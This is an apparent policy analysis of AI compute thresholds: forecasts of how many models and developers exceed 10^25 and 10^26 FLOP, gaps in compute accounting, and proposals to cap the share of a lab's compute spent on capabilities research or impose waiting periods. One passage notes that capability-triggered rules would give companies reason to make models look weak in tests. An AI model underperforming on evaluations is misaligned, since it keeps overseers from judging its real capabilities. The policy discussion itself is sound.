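A regulator's workload under a compute threshold depends on how many models and developers exceed it. In mid-2025, about 33 models from 12 developers exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and one or two models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Both model counts should rise quickly if the thresholds stay fixed. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover a fairly steady number of new models each year. These counts rely on outsiders' estimates because developers rarely publish their training compute.

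### The 2025 forecast

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will have passed various training compute thresholds by the end of 2028. Their main data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, and the historical counts they show cover 2017 to 2023. They project the total compute used for training each year, then divide it among training runs of different sizes, with the largest run set as a share of the total. This gives a distribution of models by training compute, from which they count the models above each threshold. Because the inputs are uncertain, they report medians with 90% intervals.

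To illustrate the steps with invented numbers, suppose all training in a year takes 10^28 FLOP and the largest run takes 20% of that, or 2 × 10^27. Suppose also that runs within a factor of ten of the largest, including the largest itself, take 90% of the total. Subtracting the largest run leaves 7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 14 more runs averaging 5 × 10^26. Runs between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP take another 9% of the total, enough for 15 runs averaging 6 × 10^25. So 15 models are near the frontier, and 30 are above a fixed threshold of 2 × 10^25.

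If total compute and the largest run both grow tenfold, the top band still has 15 models, but three bands, with 45 models in total, are now above the fixed line. The number of models near the frontier stays the same as long as compute is divided in the same proportions, while the number above a fixed line grows as more bands pass it.

The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). For models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median is 14 to 16 a year, with a range of 6 to 35. These yearly figures are not directly comparable with the 165 and 81, which are running totals. The median total above 10^26 FLOP rises from 24 at the end of 2026 to 47 at the end of 2027 and 81 at the end of 2028. That implies roughly 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028, compared with about 15 within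 a factor of ten of the largest run.

A frontier-relative law could also come to cover a large number of models. If it kept covering every model that was near the frontier at release, 15 new models a year would add up to 60 in four years. The total stays low only if the law stops covering older models.

The yearly count depends heavily on the share of the largest run. In the invented example, doubling that share to 40%, and doubling the other top runs with it, reduces the number near the frontier from 15 to 6. Halving it to 10% raises the number to 33. A regulator with a frontier-relative line could therefore expect a stable workload but not know its size in advance. The forecast's range for that line is proportionally about twice as wide as its interval for 10^26.

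### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) came out a month later and has higher numbers. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch's dates refer to the start of the year, so its 2027 figure is comparable to Kumar and Manning's for the end of 2026.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning, median | Epoch AI, median |
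|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 24 | About 30 |
| Start of 2028 | 47 | 80 |
| Start of 2029 | 81 | Not stated |
| Start of 2030 | Beyond the forecast | 235 |

Epoch instead starts with the cost of the hardware for the largest run, about $3 billion at the start of 2025, and assumes it grows about threefold a year to $200 billion in 2030. Chips also do more arithmetic per dollar each year, and runs get longer. Together these trends make the largest run's compute grow 4.6-fold a year. Epoch separately sets the number of notable models, which grows 18% a year, and the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, which grows 11% a year. Finally, it distributes the models across sizes in the same pattern as from 2010 to 2024.

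Kumar and Manning divide a total amount of compute among training runs, so a bigger run leaves less for the others. Epoch treats the number of models and the size of the largest run as separate inputs, and checked only afterwards whether the world could supply enough power for all the models. The first version failed, and Epoch cut the 2030 investment from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

The different historical periods may explain much of the remaining gap. Epoch AI found that the spread of model sizes varied so much from year to year that using the pattern of 2010 instead of 2017 could change its counts by up to a factor of two. The two studies differ by a factor of only 1.7 at the start of 2028. They also share most of their data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

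Epoch also considers two extreme scenarios. In the conservative one, investment levels off at $30 billion and 61 models exceed 10^26 by 2030. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and 528 models exceed that threshold. But training all 528 would take about 700 gigawatts, around seven times the power that Epoch expects all AI data centres to have in 2030. Epoch considers this scenario plausible but unlikely, so the top of the range deserves less weight than the bottom.

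The scenarios differ even more on how many models are near the frontier. The conservative scenario has 3 such models in 2030, the median 11 and the aggressive 56. At 11% annual growth, the median figure implies six or seven in 2025, about half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Epoch describes the historical trend in this count as weak. The count is therefore the least certain of the projections, although its apparent steadiness makes a frontier-relative threshold attractive.

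Epoch tested a simpler version of its method on past data. Its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four compute thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. These results are respectable, but the test extrapolated the trend in compute directly, so it did not check the forecasts of investment.

Raising a fixed threshold tenfold only briefly delays growth in the number of models it covers. In Epoch's median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after those above 10^26, and over 100 models exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030.

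The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch's figures to argue that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. The model count is probably right, but the amount of compliance work depends on what the law requires for each model. Under SB 53, the main extra duty for each new frontier model is a short report, while the risk framework covers the whole company. Ten models from one large developer therefore create far less work than one model from each of ten developers.

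### The models counted so far

Epoch AI has also compiled a list of known models above 10^25 FLOP, which stops in mid-2025. It found 33 by searching the releases of leading labs, the top of benchmark rankings and the most downloaded large models. Epoch labels nine of the compute estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. It gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the European threshold. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so small errors could remove them from the count. Epoch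 names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out.

The counts also depend on the definition of a model. Epoch's projection counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, as one model. A law that counted every released version would count many more. Both studies also count only notable models, which makes little difference near the frontier but a large one further down. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and it classed 156 of them as notable. As 10^25 falls further behind the frontier, the forecasts will leave out more of the models above it.

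A newer table from Epoch AI adds at least three models above 10^25 FLOP since mid-2025: Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI labels all three estimates speculative. Most leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, have no estimate. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, but there may well have been larger ones since.

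This makes it hard to test the forecasts. Epoch AI projected 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, but its lists include only three: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. The projection may have been too high, or the other seven may be among the models whose compute only their developers know. Epoch once expected the first model above 10^26 in 2024, but Grok-3 arrived in February 2025.

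### The developers behind them

The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, which together is more than half. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and xAI made two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia one each. Including Qwen3-Max would add Alibaba as a thirteenth developer. The European Commission has described the developers of models with systemic risk as "a handful of companies". Both descriptions can be right, because some of the 12 may not offer their models in the EU, and a provider can argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced.

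Far fewer developers have a model with a published estimate above 10^26. The most likely are the five that Epoch AI treats as the largest frontier developers.

| Developer | Largest estimate in Epoch's lists | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million in revenue, with affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | Probably | Yes |
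| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 | Probably, with later models | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | Probably, with later models | Yes |

Only the first row is well supported, because the estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is high-precision. Epoch estimates that Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be above or below the threshold. Epoch's list gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but a note in the same list groups it with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model, which suggests that the true figure may be higher.

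The size of the companies' fleets also supports the word "probably". At 30% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were each using the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025. It would be surprising if neither had used a tenth of its chips for three weeks to train one model. Still, having enough chips doesn't show that a company trained such a model, so a regulator would need the developers' own figures.

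All five developers also pass the revenue test, alone or with their affiliates. No developer in Epoch's lists clearly passes the compute test but fails the revenue test, so California's lighter tier may not apply to any developer yet. That could change as training runs of 10^26 FLOP become cheaper and new labs can afford them before they have any sales.

The Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance each earn many times California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, but the largest training compute estimates for their models are 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively. Both models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but fall below California's threshold of 10^26.

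Forecasts of developers would be more useful to a regulator than forecasts of models, and Epoch AI identifies them as future work. The list has almost three models per developer. At that ratio, the 165 models forecast above 10^25 in 2028 would come from 60 developers, but the ratio could easily change. It would rise if leading developers released models more often and fall if many newcomers each trained one model.

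### Why a steady count can hide a growing risk

On Epoch's list, the largest compute estimate before Grok-3 was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A frontier-relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would then have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and every listed model already released was above it. Grok-3 would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B would no longer have been covered on the day xAI released Grok-3, although people could use and misuse them as before.

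Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, six are above that higher threshold. They come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, the same five companies in the table above. The eight models without an estimate all belong to OpenAI or Google, so they could add to the number of models but not the number of developers. If the aim is to supervise only the leading companies, a threshold of a tenth of the largest run identified them well in 2025.

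The number of models covered is a much worse measure of danger than of a regulator's workload. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of it rises almost a hundredfold in three years. Fifteen new models might pass the threshold every year, but after three years they would need almost a hundred times as much compute to do so. The models below the threshold would also be getting more powerful. A regulator who saw 15 models each year might wrongly conclude that the risk was stable, as well as the workload.

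Epoch AI's frontier-relative definition classes a model as frontier if it was in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. If a law used rank in the same way, a developer could push a rival's model out of the top 10 by training a few slightly larger ones, and the tenth-largest model might be harmless one year and dangerous the next.

A fixed threshold can also miss new dangers even as it covers more models, because better algorithms make the models below it more capable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, just under the European threshold. It scores 149.7 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Grok 4 scores slightly lower, at 147.1, though it took about fifty times as much compute. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally capable, but a threshold anywhere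 between their compute totals would cover Grok 4 and exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Compute that the counts leave out

DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be above the EU threshold. Epoch counts compute for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, which the EU AI Act includes. An extra 3% would put the model over the threshold. An article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reports that synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though they call this an extreme case. Some of the 22 doubtful models on Epoch's list might also exceed the threshold if Epoch counted compute as the EU does.

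Compute is harder to count for distilled models. The article identifies three amounts of compute behind a distilled model: training the small model, training the large model that teaches it, and running the large model to generate the outputs it learns from. Current policies typically count only the first. If they counted all three, a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would put every small model that learned from it above the American threshold, including some that learned very little. The article also points to reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may use a lot of compute on them, and existing rules don't count it.

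Most totals include reasoning training, but an operation spent on it can improve a model far more than one spent on pre-training. GPT-4o scores 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 scores 77%. On the hardest problems in a standard maths test, GPT-4o scores 50% and o1 scores 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. o1 also thinks for longer before it answers, which may explain part of the gain. The authors believe that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

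DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, and the score on a maths competition rose from 10% to 71%. If another company had done this, it would have stayed under the European Commission's threshold for modified models, which is a third of the original compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most modifications should fall below that threshold, and R1-Zero shows that even a very important modification can do so.

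When the article appeared in 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last long. If reasoning training used a tenth as much compute as pre-training, one more tenfold increase would make them equal, and the number of chips available would then limit further growth. But the rapid growth makes the counts at 10^26 FLOP even less certain. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training reaches that threshold if reasoning training adds 4 × 10^25, and outsiders can rarely see how much it added. A regulator could give each operation of reasoning training more weight, but nobody yet knows what the weight should be or how it changes with scale.

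Training totals also leave out the compute used to run a model and the effect of tools such as a web browser, which can improve its results with no extra training. Adding up all the compute used to run a model would mostly measure its popularity. A chatbot that uses 10^15 FLOP on each of a trillion answers uses 10^27 in total, while a system that uses 10^22 FLOP on each of a thousand research problems uses only 10^25, yet the second may be more dangerous. A limit on compute per task would reflect that danger better, but users could get around it by dividing a large task into many small ones.

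According to the article, training compute is still useful as a first filter, since the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing first in the most expensive runs. But a developer that reached a cap on training compute could shift its effort to reward models, synthetic data or longer thinking, and keep improving its models without increasing the official total.

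## Limits tied to a developer's own compute

A cap on all the compute a developer uses for capabilities research would leave less room for that kind of shift, because training runs, reward models and synthetic data would all count toward the same limit. How much the cap restrains a developer depends on how much compute it has, how fast that amount is growing and what the compute is used for. Outsiders can estimate all three for the leading labs, though some of the estimates are little better than guesses.

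### How much compute the leading labs use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI chips at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, assuming that chips enter service three months after they are sold. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15% of the total. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the total.

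The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips for each year. Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 give a similar number. The estimate for Anthropic rests partly on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, over 70% of its own. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's.

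The compute available to Google's and Meta's AI labs is harder to estimate because the labs share chips with the rest of the company. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves Gemini to companies and rents chips to outsiders. Google DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommender systems. Third parties estimate that Meta's split between frontier AI and recommender systems was about 50-50 in mid-2025, before the company moved more of its effort into frontier AI. As a first guess, Epoch AI assumes that each lab has roughly half of its parent company's compute. The table shows how much compute a 20% cap on capabilities research would allow under that assumption.

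| Developer | H100-equivalents it used, end of 2025 | Allowance at 20% of those | Parent's H100-equivalents | Allowance at 20% of the parent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 340,000 | No parent | – |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 200,000 or more | No parent | – |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 120,000 to 140,000 | No separate estimate | – |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 million | 400,000 | About 4 million | 800,000 |
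| Meta's AI lab | About 1.15 million | 230,000 | 2.3 million | 460,000 |

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, well above an earlier estimate of 2.2-fold based on spending figures. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI expects roughly another fourfold rise at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but doubts that they can keep outgrowing the industry for long. If the two have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion.

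### How a developer divides its compute

The best record of how a lab divides its compute comes from Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026. Tom's Hardware works out the split from the accounts in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, though some of the figures are the outlet's own estimates.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
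|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million (5%) | $640 million (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The share for research rose even though revenue grew fourteenfold. Anthropic's 66% happens to equal the capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's example, but it includes safety research, which their category leaves out.

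The prospectus does not separate final training runs from experiments. If felipecalerof's estimate that final runs use a tenth of research compute holds for Anthropic, the company spent roughly $600 million on final runs in the half-year, at least $5.3 billion on experiments, other research and internal use, and $2.4 to $3 billion on serving people outside the company. A rule covering only final runs would then apply to about 7% of the compute bill.

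Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a theoretical reason to expect a more even split between training and use. It argues that labs should use comparable amounts of compute for the two, assuming they can trade one against the other while keeping performance constant. In its opening example, OpenAI's models were producing about 36 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a year. A typical model trained on about 10 trillion, but each token takes roughly three times as much compute in training, so the two totals were about the same. The argument mostly leaves out experiments, which seem to be Anthropic's largest use of compute, so a regulator can't use it to determine a normal share for research.

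Shares of spending can also differ from shares of compute. Suppose a lab uses 60 chip-hours for research, bought on long contracts at $2 an hour, and 40 for customers, bought on short contracts at $4 an hour. Research accounts for 60% of the chip-hours but only 43% of the spending. This problem affects Anthropic, which buys short-term capacity at a higher price when demand exceeds what it has.

Counting chips would be no better, because the same chip can switch between training models and running them for customers within a day. At Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres that Anthropic uses, most chips ran models for customers in late 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused the training during the day, when customers came back. A count of training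 chips taken at noon would therefore have found none.

### The compute reallocation proposal

Dean and Larsen get around this by counting *GPU-hours*. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. In their proposal, a company keeps a database of every job that runs on its chips. The database records who ran the job, on what type of chip and when, and sorts jobs into research, external inference, internal inference and monitoring. For inference and monitoring, it also records which model ran and how many tokens the model processed. For inference, it also records whether the output later fed into training.

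The record for each research job also lists the code and data the job used, any jobs or AI agents it started, and the agent that started it, if there was one. A staff member may ask a model to improve some code, and the model may then launch a hundred experiments. The request itself uses almost no compute, but an auditor can use these links to trace the experiments back to it.

The company then converts all GPU-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and publishes the conversion ratios. The ratios affect the result if different work runs on different chips. For example, a company might use 300 hours on a new chip for research and 700 hours on an older one for customers. If both chips count equally, research is 30% of the total. If the new chip counts double, research is 46%.

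Next, people and AI systems sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities research. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The category is deliberately broad so that a company can't keep a project out of it by pointing to a safety benefit. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from non-capabilities research.

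The base is all the compute that the company uses, so rented chips, customer service and idle chips all count.

The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, for example 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If mislabelled projects took up a tenth of that category's compute, a sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. If they took up a hundredth, it would miss them all about 74% of the time. Sampling therefore exposes large errors much more reliably than small ones, but readers must still be able to recognise capabilities research from a project's description.

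Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires of large frontier developers. Later they would move it into financial statements or a regulation with penalties heavy enough to deter false reports. They expect a chief executive who has to sign such a statement would order a good deal of internal checking first.

In one illustration, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share used for serving customers rises from about 20% to 51%. The remaining 29% covers everything else, including safety research, monitoring and idle chips.

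A company under pressure could game the classification, and Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure.

How much a 6% error matters depends on the cap. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, a developer that reports using 20% under a 20% cap might be using 26%, which is 30% more than the rule allows. For a fleet that quadruples every year, that excess equals a little over two months of growth, which a regulator could probably tolerate. But the AI Futures Project's two floors leave only 5% of compute for capabilities research, so the same error would more than double the permitted amount. Very low caps are the hardest to evade by inflating the base, as the second section showed, but they also require the most accurate audits.

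Better technology may help. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (amodo) describes technology intended to let a company prove, for example, that certain chips only ran models and did no training, so that others need not trust its documents. Researchers are working on the components and on pilot systems. Such a proof would show whether a job was inference, but not whether its output helped to build the next model.

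### The cap on real fleets

If a developer cut research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and its total compute grew fourfold a year, it would be back to its old amount of research compute after about ten months. Recent spending suggests a similar growth rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 were 300% higher than a year earlier, a fourfold increase. If growth fell to threefold, in line with the world's chips, the delay would be 13 months, and at twofold it would be 21. A cap on research's share of compute may therefore cause a longer delay in 2030 than in 2027, if labs are growing more slowly by then because they have no more of other people's compute to take over.

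Anthropic has also signed contracts for much of its future growth. Tom's Hardware puts its announced deals at roughly $800 billion in total, and calculates that the five with the largest stated values would cost about $103 billion a year once everything has been delivered. A 20% cap would then allow $20.6 billion a year of research spending. That is over 1.7 times what Anthropic spent without a cap in the first half of 2026, when training, research and internal use cost it about $12 billion on an annual basis. The comparison is rough because the deliveries stretch over many years, but if chips get cheaper, the difference in compute would be larger than the difference in spending.

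Anthropic can't easily cancel most of these contracts, and many require it to pay whether or not it uses the chips, so it has a strong reason to find paying work for them. Doing so pads the base, even if nobody involved has thought about a cap.

The cap could make the fleet grow faster. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers, and the company says demand exceeded its available compute. Cutting research from 66% to 20% would have freed about $4.1 billion of compute. If customers had paid for that compute at only a quarter of the existing rate, it would have brought in another $7 billion, which Anthropic could have spent on more chips. In the longer run the cap might slow the fleet's growth, because customers may leave a developer whose models improve slowly, though they would have fewer alternatives if the rule slowed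 every developer.

For a lab within a larger company, basing a cap on the parent's compute instead of the lab's own raises the cap by about a factor of two. Suppose Google DeepMind uses 2 million H100-equivalents and devotes 66% of them, or 1.32 million, to capabilities research. A cap of 20% of its own compute would reduce that to 400,000, a 3.3-fold cut. A cap of 20% of Google's 4 million would reduce it to 800,000, a 1.65-fold cut. If compute grows fourfold a year, the first cap would set capabilities research compute back by about ten months and the second by about four. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, so they would face the full cut while Google DeepMind faced half of it.

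Counting chips by owner would cause another problem, because labs rent chips from each other's parent companies. Anthropic has agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI. If the base were the chips a company owns, this data centre would add 60,000 H100-equivalents to xAI's research allowance, though xAI couldn't use its chips, and nothing to Anthropic's. If one rule counted chips by owner and another by user, the same chips would raise both companies' allowances. Dean and Larsen avoid this by counting the chips a company uses.

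The base could also include the chips on which cloud companies run a developer's models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50%. A 25% increase would add 425,000 H100-equivalents to the base and 85,000 to the research allowance. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue from these chips but doesn't control how they are used, which seems a good reason to leave them out.

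### Objections to pacing by share

The AI Futures Project's main doubt about constant shares, as the second section described, is that most of the delay they produce comes too early. It proposes that the government keep measuring the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, with something like Epoch's Capabilities Index, and tighten the shares whenever progress is too fast. This would also deal with growth in the fleet, because the regulator would respond to the models' capabilities regardless of how many chips were used to produce them. But companies would have a reason to make their models look weak in tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the models further on the tested tasks.

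Its floor for safety research would also start low, at about 5% of compute, so that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The floor would rise towards 25% only if the published results showed real progress on safety. Publication is the main safeguard, because a company that did capabilities research with this compute would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. But a company that has to publish its code may keep its best systems out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less useful.

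Another criticism concerns the chips that accumulate while a limit is in force. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticizes a different AI Futures Project plan, in which the United States and China halt progress in AI software while they build huge amounts of compute. If the deal broke down, that compute would speed up the explosion in capabilities that the deal was meant to prevent. The objection is weaker against a share cap, because lifting the cap would only return research to the level it would have reached anyway. The cap makes matters worse only if revenue from the extra customers has paid for more chips, or if a sudden jump to that level is more dangerous than a steady climb.

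Others worry that American labs would lose ground to China. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting the labs' compute would erase a good part of their lead but probably not all of it. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. When American labs slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy.

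It is less clear who would impose the cap. Anthropic has in effect ruled out adopting one alone. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company tells investors that pacing has to apply to the whole industry, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get its models to speed up its own research. A company that believes this won't volunteer to cut that research by 70%. The AI Futures Project argues that the American government could require pacing today with little preparation. It may be right about the practical side, but a mandatory cap would probably need a new law, because no existing statute mentions how companies allocate compute and an agency has only the powers Congress has given it.

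Such a law would be more acceptable if it did nothing at first. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and at what level. The government would push a company to move resources into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely only if the company passed that level. This arrangement suits the uncertainty of Fist and colleagues, who work on the same proposals and are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. But a share cap that came into force this way would immediately run into the padding problem, because spreading existing AI more widely means running more chips for customers.

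### Earlier limits with a relative base

The American government came closest to capping a share of a company's own compute with the AI Diffusion Rule, whose 25% and 7% limits restricted where chips were located, not how they were used. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule rescinding it also abolished the authorisation for data centres. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there is no record of how companies would have behaved near the limits.

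OpenAI made the best-known promise of this type in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. That wording fixed the base in 2023, though many people remember the promise as 20% of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI's compute triples every year, the promised amount falls to 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

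OpenAI's actual growth gives a similar result. It had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, or about 1.2% of what it had two years later. The true amount could have been larger, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The same wording would have made a cap severe. If OpenAI had promised to use no more than a fifth of its 2023 compute for capabilities research, it would have had to keep almost 99% of its chips out of that work by the end of 2025. As a company's compute grows, a fixed base weakens a floor and tightens a cap. A safety floor therefore needs a base that grows with the company, while a cap on risky research needs a fixed one.

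The team did not last long enough for growth in OpenAI's compute to matter. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised 20%. The promise included no schedule, published accounts or auditor, so outsiders could never have checked it. A disclosure like Dean and Larsen's would have revealed the shortfall within weeks.

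Two early company policies used the previous model as the base. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for such tests on several occasions, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from half as many operations, each operation counts double.

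Effective compute is a better measure of what a model can do than raw compute. Suppose a developer's training runs grow fourfold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows twelvefold, so a fourfold threshold would trigger new tests about every seven months and a twofold threshold about every three. With raw compute, the intervals would be twelve and six months. But only the developer can calculate effective compute, because measuring an algorithm's efficiency depends on experiments that outsiders don't see. There is also no standard way to express gains from reasoning training as a multiple of ordinary training.

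Both companies have since moved away from these multiples. In October 2024 Anthropic began to compare each model with the last one that had been fully tested. It required another full assessment if the new model's improvement on automated tests in risky areas was equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Its policy since February 2026 relies instead on periodic risk reports about its models. OpenAI's April 2025 revision sets no multiple and requires tests for frontier models that the company plans to release and for other systems that substantially advance capabilities. These rules rely more on judgment, which makes them harder to evade by adjusting a number but also harder for outsiders to enforce.

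### Waiting periods and limits on the model itself

Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. The wait is measured in days, not as a share of a developer's compute, so it would affect a lab the same way whether the lab is independent or part of Google.

A fixed wait also has more effect when progress is fast. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. If it can't start until a 90-day wait is over, the cycle lengthens to 270 days, so progress takes 1.5 times as long. If automated research has shortened the cycle to 30 days, the wait makes it 120, and progress takes four times as long. In practice the delay would be shorter than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. The effect of a share cap doesn't automatically grow in this way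 as progress speeds up.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month version is much stricter. In the project's modelling, this rule allows faster progress than the compute floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones, which the project prefers. The public might also get to use a model before the company's own researchers did, giving others time to find its faults. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should not mind the rule much, because if they are right, its drawbacks will be very small.

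It is hard to decide when a waiting period should start and what it should forbid. Developers keep training a model after its first version is ready. If every update restarted the waiting period, companies could hardly use any model for research, but if no update did, a developer could present a much better model as an update to an old one. An auditor also has to judge whether a given task counts as AI research. The logs in Dean and Larsen's proposal would help because they record which model ran and when, and the two discuss using the same system to verify such delays. A waiting period avoids the problem of choosing a base but needs much of the same inspection as a share cap.

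Other waiting rules apply to releases. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests a minimum time between one lab's frontier releases, which the participants could shorten together if an outsider didn't observe it. This rule is far easier to check because releases are public. But a company can still use unreleased models in its own research, so capabilities inside the lab can grow as fast as before. ChinaTalk points out that a release delay may still preserve the American lead, because if American labs hold each model for six more months, their Chinese competitors have to wait six more months to learn from it.

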